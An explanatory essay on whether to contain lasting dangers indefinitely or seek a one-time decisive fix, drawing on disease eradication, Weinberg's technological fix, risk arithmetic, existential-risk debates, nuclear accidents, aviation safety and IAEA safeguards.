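# Containing a dangerous technology indefinitely or seeking a decisive fix

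## What containment and a decisive fix are

Societies deal with lasting dangers in two broad ways. They can keep a danger within limits through work that never ends, as they do with influenza, which requires a new vaccine every year. Or they can try to end the danger for good, as they did with smallpox, a disease that no longer exists. The same choice comes up with nuclear weapons, software flaws and advanced AI.

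The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts every February to choose the viruses for the northern hemisphere's influenza vaccines, and every September for the southern hemisphere's, according to WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026). In February 2026 it changed all three strains, partly because of a new variant, subclade K. The variant had emerged too late to be included in the previous vaccine, so the shots did not match the viruses in circulation, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. No final vaccine is in prospect. Influenza passes between humans and other species, and eradicating such diseases is impossible or too difficult, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025).

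A worldwide campaign had brought smallpox infections to zero by 1980. The campaign had a great deal of political will behind it and three other advantages: smallpox had no animal host, its vaccine gave lifelong immunity, and its symptoms were plain enough for health workers to find the cases. Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been brought to zero, according to *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research*.

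*Containment* means keeping a danger within limits through work that has no end date, such as inspection, patching or surveillance. A *decisive fix* is a measure meant to remove a danger for good, so that this work can stop or shrink greatly. A fix can fail, and even a successful one may leave some danger behind. *Residual risk* is the chance of catastrophe that remains in each year after the fix. *Concentrated risk* is risk gathered in one system, organisation or event, so that a single failure harms everyone who depends on it. For example, a town that replaces a hundred private wells with one treatment plant removes the small danger posed by each well but creates a larger one, because a failure at the plant could harm the whole town.

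Most real measures fall between containment and a decisive fix. Public health has the most careful vocabulary for these intermediate measures. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out a scale that specialists developed at a 1997 workshop.

| Level | Result | Does the work go on? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
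| Elimination of disease | No cases in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to prevent its return | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

A country that reaches zero cases may therefore still have to keep working, because travellers can bring the infection back. A 1982 report on an international eradication conference already described elimination as "reversible by importation", according to *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the term in malaria control. The empty last row is an example of residual risk, since even smallpox is gone only from nature and the virus still exists.

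### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known case for replacing endless persuasion with engineering comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped design the first nuclear reactors and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether a "Quick Technological Fix" could get round problems that most people considered social. He used "social engineering" to mean reformers' attempts to change what people want to do through laws, moral teaching, schooling and organisation.

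Weinberg argued that technical problems are easier to solve than social ones, partly because fewer people have to decide. In his account, a social problem exists because many people behave in a way that harms society. A reformer has to persuade them one by one to give up something now for a shared benefit later, and people resist even when the change would do them good. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was a relatively simple task. Engineers can also tell more easily whether a plan is feasible and whether it has worked, whereas nobody knows exactly when a city has been renewed or when its air is clean enough.

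So he proposed changing the technology around people rather than their motives. If people waste water, engineers can produce more from seawater. If people keep driving drunk, manufacturers can build cars that protect them in a crash.

The intrauterine device, a contraceptive that sits in the womb, is the example that most closely matches the distinction between containment and a fix. The pill works only if a woman takes it every day, and a brief lapse can undo the previous month's effort, whereas the device requires one decision. Weinberg called it a "one-shot method" and thought that experience in India already showed how much more easily women accepted it. He granted that it dealt with only part of the problem in places where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, the historian Sean Johnston (2018) noted that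 the device needs little attention from the woman but always involves a medical authority. Fixes of this kind may work best when they shift power to experts from the people who have the problem.

In his boldest example, Weinberg argued that the hydrogen bomb came nearer than anything else to a technological fix for war. It had made large-scale war so plainly suicidal that leaders held back out of self-preservation, even though they had become no more tolerant, and he thought it had surely helped to make the Soviet Union less militant. Asked to choose between religious leaders and weapons technologists as makers of peace, he would "vote for the weapons technologist". He offered no test of the claim, though *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (Sætra and Selinger, 2024) points out that the idea that nuclear weapons deter large wars is still fairly mainstream among scholars of international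 relations. If Weinberg was right, the bomb is also a very clear case of concentrated risk, because it makes large wars rarer by making the next one enormously worse.

Weinberg himself conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state lasts until a large enough disturbance tips it into a different one. The peace imposed by the bomb was metastable in the short term because whoever struck first would still have an advantage, and in the long term because the gap between rich and poor nations remained. Weinberg proposed a further technology for each weakness. Civil defence would make a first strike less tempting. Huge nuclear plants would turn seawater into fresh water for farming, and he estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough of them to feed more than ten million additional people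 each year. He expected large desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but the Johnson administration did not take up the scheme he and his allies developed.

The essay ends much more modestly than it begins. Weinberg wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering" and that its main contribution may be to buy time for slower social change. This makes the fix much less decisive, because its value then depends on what people do with the time, and someone has to keep it working in the meantime.

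### When a technical fix works

Weinberg told a colleague that he wanted a general method for finding problems that engineers could solve in this way. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered something close to one in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read, two activities that everyone values and many people study. Vaccination has made enormous progress, but there is little compelling evidence that reading instruction has improved, even over a century. They drew three rules from this contrast. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules and quotes both men.

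1. The technology must itself embody most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine takes care of almost every variable that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what the two called a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. What works in teaching reading varies much more from one setting to another.
2. People must be able to judge the results by clear criteria that few of them dispute. Vaccines have met opposition from the beginning, but their effect is hard to argue with, and this lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators work together. No method of teaching reading has won that kind of lasting agreement.
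3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core two centuries ago, before anyone understood why it worked. Reading research is still looking for one.

When a problem fails these tests, knowledge has to reach people through training, incentives, organisations and policy, and progress becomes much harder. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted governments to continue research on such problems but stop promising quick results. On climate change, the rules led them to favour machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air over low-carbon energy. Steven Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, expected this conclusion to start an argument.

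In the Breakthrough Institute's *Liberalism's Modest Proposals*, Sarewitz later added a case in which a fix had worked better than reform. Over several decades, infant mortality in the United States fell at about the same rate among poor and minority babies as among better-off ones, almost entirely because of medical technology for pregnancy, birth and newborn care. More than forty years of policies to improve poor women's care and nutrition in pregnancy had little or no measurable effect on birth outcomes nationwide. But the gap did not change, and Black infants still died at roughly twice the rate of white ones. Whether the technology counts as a fix therefore depends on whether the problem was infant mortality or the inequality in it.

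The rules are a rough guide. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard device to improve. The economists recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising projects.

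The rules have a further limit that matters more for the choice between containment and a fix. They help to predict whether a technology will work, but not whether the work can ever stop. Influenza vaccines fit the rules reasonably well, because the vaccine does most of the job itself and manufacturers start from a standard product that they update. Smallpox vaccine fits them too. Yet smallpox vaccine has ended a disease, while influenza vaccine needs a new formulation every year, because the viruses differ. Dowdle's conditions for eradication take account of such differences by including whether the agent depends on humans to survive, alongside an effective intervention and a practical way to detect infection. Dowdle also warned that verdicts based on these conditions can change as tools improve. Neither list takes into account that an enemy state or a computer criminal can study a defence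 and look for a way round it, whereas a virus adapts without planning to.

### How the idea spread, and who objected

Weinberg named the technological fix, but the idea was older. In the 1920s Howard Scott, who led a movement that wanted engineers to run society, liked to tell a story about streetcars. Passengers kept riding on the outside platforms and falling off, and neither laws nor public education stopped them, so engineers built cars without platforms. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the story through decades of the movement's speeches and postcards. The chemist Richard Meier wrote in 1956 that one could often restate a social problem as an engineering problem and then solve it.

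The Watts riots in Los Angeles in August 1965 prompted Weinberg to propose air conditioning for slum housing, since riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He wrote to a White House science adviser with the idea two days after the riots ended, and soon estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He admitted that it sounded cynical, but defended it as a way to make riots less likely until deeper changes could take hold. Johnston found no written reply. Weinberg's 1966 essay, however, ran in seven periodicals within about a year, as he pressed editors to reprint it.

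Critics soon objected that Weinberg had defined the problems too narrowly. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and polio vaccine as sensible fixes because they suit values that people already hold, but thought poverty was far harder to fix. Meier, whom Weinberg had cited as an ally, turned against his plan for giant nuclear-powered farming and industrial centres. Meier wrote that earlier complexes like these had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected laws, customs, education and management. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that technical fixes tend to protect current ways of life, and that they seem reasonable largely because their supporters frame the problem narrowly. Weinberg answered that social fixes have side effects too, and that they go wrong more often than technical ones because they reach deeper, naming Marx as an example.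 This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a flawed technology with an ideal reform.

His own career gave the critics some support. He left his post as director of Oak Ridge in 1973, after publicly criticizing reactor safety, and went on to propose guarded "nuclear parks" run by a permanent "priesthood" of specialists, a large-scale form of containment. By 1988 he was writing that the history of nuclear power seemed to show that risky technology was incompatible with liberal democracy. He never changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, and after the Cold War ended he felt that events had vindicated him. That may be so, but several decades could also easily pass without a nuclear war if the bomb carried a modest risk every year and the world was lucky.

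"Technological fix" is now mostly used as an insult. The historian Thomas Hughes concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix", and Johnston (2020), in *The Future for Fixing*, writes that promoters of a fix typically name the people it will help and neglect those it may harm. Sætra and Selinger want to restore the term's neutral meaning. They argue that past failures make the next one more likely but not certain, and that critics tend to understate how hard it is to change behaviour quickly.

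### Where each approach can go wrong

Containment depends on people continuing the work after the danger is out of sight. For leprosy, health agencies adopted "elimination as a public health problem" as a target partly because it attracts political support, although the phrase describes control. Where reaching the target led to cuts in the work, progress stalled at best, and at worst the disease could rebound, according to *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*. Containment can also weaken while funders remain committed, because the danger itself can change, as influenza does, or the technology behind it can become cheaper and spread to more people. Even a small yearly risk adds up if the work has to go on forever, so the first question to ask about any such arrangement is what could weaken it.

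A decisive fix can fail, as the campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws did. Dowdle says such failures waste money, damage credibility and take attention from other diseases. These losses are serious, but they leave the world in roughly as much danger as before. If a peace kept by nuclear weapons failed, however, the result would be far worse than the wars those weapons prevent. Anyone who proposes to end a danger for good therefore has to answer both whether the plan will work and what would make it more dangerous than the problem.

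## Comparing a yearly risk with a one-time risk

The danger of containment builds up year by year, while much of the danger of a decisive fix comes when someone carries it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these two patterns in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about advanced AI. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer one stays in it. A *step risk* comes from making a particular change and ends once the change is complete. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a *transition risk* in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival.

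Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that if nobody tries to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. That is a reason to end the exposure early. Going faster doesn't generally reduce a step risk in the same way, and Bostrom notes that running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

The EA Forum links state risks mainly with natural dangers and step risks with man-made ones. Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern well. Inventing them was a single step, but the arsenals have created some danger every year since. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the first superintelligent AI as a pure step risk, on the grounds that afterwards either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent all other catastrophes. That amounts to assuming zero residual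 risk, which is a strong assumption about any technology.

### Adding up the years

Let h be the yearly risk, meaning the chance that containment fails catastrophically in a given year if it has not failed before. To get through n years, the world has to get through each one in turn, so the chance of survival is a product:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

When h is small, 1 − h is very close to exp(−h), where exp is the exponential function. Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents, which gives a much simpler formula:

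chance of survival ≈ exp(−H), where H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

For example, a yearly risk of 0.1% over 100 years gives H = 0.1 and a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance is slightly below 10% because each year's risk applies only if containment has not already failed.

Now suppose that a fix has a one-time risk q of causing a catastrophe, and that the yearly risks remaining afterwards add up to H′. The world has to survive both, so its chance is (1 − q) × exp(−H′). This is better than continuing with containment when

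q < 1 − exp(−(H − H′))

For small risks, the right-hand side is roughly H − H′. So a fix is worth carrying out if its one-time risk is smaller than the total yearly risk it removes.

The table compares three forms of containment with a decisive fix. Each form of containment starts with a yearly risk of 0.1%, while the fix has a one-time risk of 5% and leaves no risk afterward.

| Yearly risk | H over 100 years | Chance of catastrophe under containment | Safer choice |
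|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2% a year | 0.312 | 27% | Fix |
| Stays constant | 0.100 | 9.5% | Fix |
| Falls 2% a year | 0.043 | 4.2% | Containment |

In the first year, nobody could tell these three cases apart by measuring the risk. Which option is safer depends on the direction the risk is moving. If the risk falls by 2% a year forever, H never exceeds 0.05 and the chance of catastrophe over all time is 4.9%, so containment stays very slightly safer than the fix over any time horizon.

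With a constant or growing risk, the answer depends on the time horizon. Under containment, the chance of catastrophe reaches 5% after about 51 years if the yearly risk is constant, and after about 36 years if it grows. Someone who cared only about the next 30 years would reject the fix in all three cases.

Real fixes are usually less complete than this one. If the fix only halved a constant yearly risk, to 0.05%, then over a century the highest acceptable one-time risk would be 4.9%, and a 5% gamble would no longer be worthwhile. Over two centuries, the limit would rise to 9.5%, and the 5% gamble would be worthwhile again.

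A fix can also fail harmlessly, as the malaria eradication campaign did, and leave the old yearly risk in place. If the yearly risk is a constant 0.1% and the fix has only an even chance of working, the highest one-time risk worth accepting to avoid a century of yearly risk drops from 9.5% to just under 5.0%.

All these comparisons treat the two catastrophes as equally bad. If a failed fix would do ten times as much harm as failed containment, the fix would reduce expected harm over the century only if its one-time risk were below about 1%, rather than 9.5%.

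### When waiting pays

A fix may become safer with more research, so the choice is often about when to act. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares deciding when to launch a superintelligent AI to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The disease carries a small risk of death every day, while the operation carries a large risk all at once. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient has to survive until then.

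The rule for waiting follows from comparing one year with the next. A year's delay lowers the one-time risk by some amount and exposes the world to another year of containment. Waiting therefore pays as long as

yearly fall in q > h × (1 − q)

Because q is usually small, the rule is roughly to wait while the one-time risk is falling by more percentage points a year than containment adds. If the fix would leave some residual risk, only h minus that residual risk counts against waiting another year. Bostrom credits a version of this rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

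Suppose that the one-time risk starts at 5%, research reduces it by a tenth each year, and containment has a constant yearly risk of 0.1%. In the first year, research lowers the one-time risk by half a percentage point, five times the risk that waiting adds. The reductions shrink as the fix gets safer, and after 16 years, waiting another year would add more risk than it removes. By then the one-time risk is about 0.9%, and the total risk, including the 16 years of waiting, is 2.5%, half the risk of acting at once.

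Faster research can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. If it halved the one-time risk every year, the best time to act would come after only five years. If it reduced the risk by just 1% a year, the first year's gain would be 0.05 percentage points, less than the risk from waiting that year, so it would be best to act immediately. Bostrom finds the same pattern for superintelligence, where moderately slow progress on safety leads to the longest waits.

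Under this rule, the best time to act depends on who is deciding. A government that fears attack may face a 1% yearly risk to its own survival while humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1%. If the fix carries the same 5% risk, that government would do best to act at once, although everyone else would be safer if it waited 16 years. A fix that one state or company can carry out alone is therefore likely to come too early for the rest of the world.

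The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, and includes their deaths from age and disease among the dangers of waiting. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no weight to future generations. A person with 40 years to live faces a yearly risk of roughly 2.5%, so even a very large one-time risk can be worth taking for a much longer life. Humanity can continue for a very long time even though each person dies, so anyone who cares about its survival should accept only a much smaller one-time risk.

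### When nobody knows the yearly risk

For rare disasters, even experts may be unable to estimate the yearly risk to within a factor of ten. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The world has a 95% chance of surviving 500 years at the lower risk and less than a 1% chance at the higher one. The overall chance of survival is the average of these two chances, which is 48%. Using the average yearly risk of about 0.5% would wrongly give 8%.

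Uncertainty about the rate makes containment look better over long periods than the average rate suggests, because there is a substantial chance that the danger was always small. Survival is also evidence for the lower rate, which would be about 140 times as likely as the higher one after 500 years without a catastrophe.

Shorter records are much weaker evidence. Eighty years without a catastrophe would be almost certain at the lower rate, but would also happen 45% of the time at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower rate only to 69%. Anyone who infers from the decades since 1945 that nuclear deterrence is safe, as Weinberg did after the Cold War, is in roughly this position.

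Finding out which rate is correct can be worth a delay. In this example, containment has a 32% chance of failing within a century, so a fix with a 5% one-time risk is clearly better than continued containment. But if researchers could discover the true rate, the world would need the fix only if the rate was 1%, and the overall risk would drop to about 3%. It would be worth waiting up to about four years for the answer, after which the danger of waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding an unnecessary fix.

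### Can the risk keep falling?

Containment can be safe indefinitely if its yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Ord applies this idea to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. He calls the goal *existential security*, when this risk is low and stays low.

*The Precipice* shows why keeping existential risk low is not enough. If humanity reduced the risk to 1% a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. This is because the falling risks add up to only 10%, whereas the sum of a constant 1% risk grows without limit.

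Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state that long-run survival is possible only if the total risk over all time is finite. Some risks fail this test even though they fall every year. If the risk were 0.1% in the first year, half of 0.1% in the second, a third of 0.1% in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit, although extremely slowly. A constant but tiny risk may be good enough in practice if the future has an end, such as the death of the last stars.

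Existential security is closer to containment than to a decisive fix, because people have to keep managing dangers and getting better at it. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because institutions and knowledge built now can reduce the risk in many later centuries, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to discover. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said he pictures the present period as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, not a cliff edge it can step back from.

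The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that people who hold this view have not shown that the risk will fall. He calls their assumption the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, the danger is high for a limited period and then drops permanently to a very low level.

Thorstad challenges the belief that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth just a tenth of a century of human life, because another disaster would probably follow before long.

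The value becomes enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. With two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, the same reduction is worth 160 centuries, but if the later risk is 1% a century, it is worth only 1.6. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is again worth about a tenth of a century, however safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad's later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

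*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting a large fall:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad replies that advocates rarely explain how this would happen, or why it would reduce the risk enough. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would make a large country's government care about at most twenty times as many people, and he thinks that the risk has to fall by far more than that.
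- Richer societies may spend more on safety. He doubts that they will spend enough, since each country benefits from the efforts of others. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because the means to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could be used to steer one towards it.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord himself puts all natural risks in the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Settlements in the solar system would offer little protection from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

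Thorstad leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting a single entity in charge of managing the risks. This would be a decisive fix, so it would carry a concentrated risk.

The most developed reply concerns wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it, and offer a mechanism. In their model, better technology directly increases the yearly risk, but society can reduce it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. The yearly risk is proportional to

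A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, and α and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. They assume that β is larger than α, so restraint is relatively powerful.

With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, if technology improves fourfold and society allows itself only 40% of the consumption this makes possible, the risk falls by 36% while actual consumption rises by 60%. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible government would choose ever greater restraint. The yearly risk would first rise and then fall, and if people's desire for more consumption weakened quickly enough, the total risk over all years would be finite.

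This answers one of Thorstad's criticisms of an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which the danger came from consumption rather than technology. It does not address his doubt that governments will act sensibly, because a model of optimal policy can show only that a permanent fall in risk is possible. Judging how likely that fall is requires evidence of how governments actually behave.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that if technology stopped advancing, the yearly risk would stay above zero for ever and eventually lead to a catastrophe. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) repeat this point and criticise earlier studies for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. Faster progress can shorten the time that the world spends in each dangerous condition, but their argument assumes that all technologies speed up together. In an example from the 2024 version,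 safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

A simpler reply to Thorstad is that a permanent fall in risk only has to be possible. If humanity can never reach a safe condition, its future will be fairly short whatever anyone does, so people who care about the distant future should act on the chance that a safe condition is reachable. This is a reasonable argument for looking for such a condition, but a much weaker one for taking a large one-time risk to reach it, because that risk is worth taking only if the safety lasts.

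Thorstad's objection applies to the simpler comparisons too. The claim that containment will improve by 2% a year needs evidence, and so does the claim that the residual risk will stay low after a fix meant to end the danger for good.

### Why a yearly risk rises or falls

The United States handled its nuclear weapons less carefully after the Cold War. On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody knew the warheads were missing for about 36 hours, until a ground crew at Barksdale noticed them several hours after the bomber landed.

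The rules required staff to check the missiles several times, including in the storage building, before loading and before take-off. Any of these checks could have revealed the mistake, but the crews skipped them or did them badly. Two task forces, one from the Defense Science Board under the retired general Larry Welch and the other under the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, reported on the causes in 2008. Both described a long decline in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear work. In 1992 the Air Force had dissolved Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and its bomber crews had turned mainly to conventional missions.

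In March 2008, officials also discovered that the military had sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan in 2006 instead of helicopter batteries. Defence Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's top civilian and its top general that June.

The Minot flight caused no injuries, and one incident cannot establish a yearly risk. Worse accidents happened in the 1960s, when bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland and scattered plutonium. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the Greenland crash in 1968, which removed a large source of danger. The total risk of an accident may therefore have been lower in 2007 than in 1968, even though crews took less care each time they moved a weapon. They became less vigilant once the work seemed less important, which is one way containment can decay.

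Commercial aviation, by contrast, has become steadily safer. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has tracked the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will die in an accident or attack. He and Jan Reig Torra updated the worldwide figures in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024).

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
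| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of death per airline boarding has fallen by roughly 7% a year for half a century. If a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe fell at that rate forever, the chance of catastrophe over all time would be only 1.4%. Total airline deaths have fallen more slowly than the risk per boarding because many more people now fly, and the risk is still much higher in some countries than in others. Even so, these figures show that containment can improve for decades without a decisive fix.

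Researchers disagree about how far other organisations can do the same. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Their approach became known as *high-reliability theory*, which attributes the low number of accidents to leaders who put safety first, backup systems and repeated checks, constant training that lets staff on the spot make decisions, and learning from mistakes.

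In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to stop it.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, even though the military's ample money, strict discipline and strong incentive to avoid accidents seemed to favour high-reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters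 armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off. The alarm system was meant to make the weapons safer, but in this case it created the danger.

Sagan later argued that adding checks can make people less careful, because each person relies on the others. The Minot flight fits this explanation well. The procedure required several checks, but they gave little protection once each crew assumed that another had done its job.

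La Porte and Rochlin replied to their critics that they had tried to describe what unusually safe organisations do, and had stressed how hard it is to sustain, but had never claimed that any organisation could avoid accidents for ever. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and it is more useful to ask which conditions allow an organisation to keep learning.

Aviation has unusually good conditions for learning from failures. Airlines operate so many flights that even rare faults show up. Crashes are public, independent investigators publish their findings, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. Airlines lose customers when their planes crash, and the crew share the passengers' danger. Nuclear weapons units have few accidents to learn from, and Sagan found that secrecy and fear of blame often kept them from learning from those they had.

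Aviation's safety record is only limited reassurance for people managing much larger dangers, because airlines became safer partly by studying crashes that killed thousands of people. Ord told Fitch that humanity cannot use trial and error against existential risks, because it would not survive the first error. Organisations that contain such dangers have to learn from near misses instead, which are easy to hide. The public found out about the Minot flight only because military officers told a newspaper.

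## Nuclear safeguards: inspection without an end date

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks whether governments are diverting civil nuclear material, such as reactor fuel, to weapons. These checks are called *safeguards*. They are difficult because a government that is secretly building a nuclear weapon can hide a great deal.

Most of the agency's authority comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but have promised to pursue disarmament. The other members have promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The treaty was originally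 set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the inspections have no end date.

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the most dangerous nuclear plants. The IAEA only inspects such plants, and it cannot stop a government from building a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's standard agreement, which sets the goal as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The risk of detection may deter a government from trying, and if it doesn't, timely detection gives other countries some time to respond.

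### How the checks work

A government first declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material each one holds, receives and sends out. Inspectors compare the buildings with the declared designs, and each facility's records with the government's reports. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. As long as both stay intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If it is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened in the gap.

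Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust, which laboratories analyze to find out how far a plant has enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 3–5% for most power reactors and roughly 90% for weapons. Laboratories can measure this share in a single particle. In January 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant, which officially enriched uranium to 60%, contained particles at 83.7%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations.

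The IAEA measures its performance in *significant quantities*, each roughly the amount of material from which someone might make a first bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The agency also has a *timeliness goal* for each kind of material, the time within which it aims to detect a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
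|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. The goal for used fuel is three months because someone would first have to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive rods.

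Even a month may be too long. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) reports that US State Department planners privately warned in 1968 that a treaty member could stockpile weapons-usable fuel, call it peaceful and come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal. Inspectors could account for every gram of such a stockpile and still give very little warning.

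### The limits of measurement

Fuel rods are easy to count. The difficulty comes at plants that handle plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid, where some always sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. At these plants, inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg, almost four significant quantities. The difference could be due to theft or ordinary measurement error.

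Marvin Miller of MIT examined this problem in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990), and the physicist Edwin Lyman returned to it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Lyman explains that measurement errors at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel were typically about 1%. For a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

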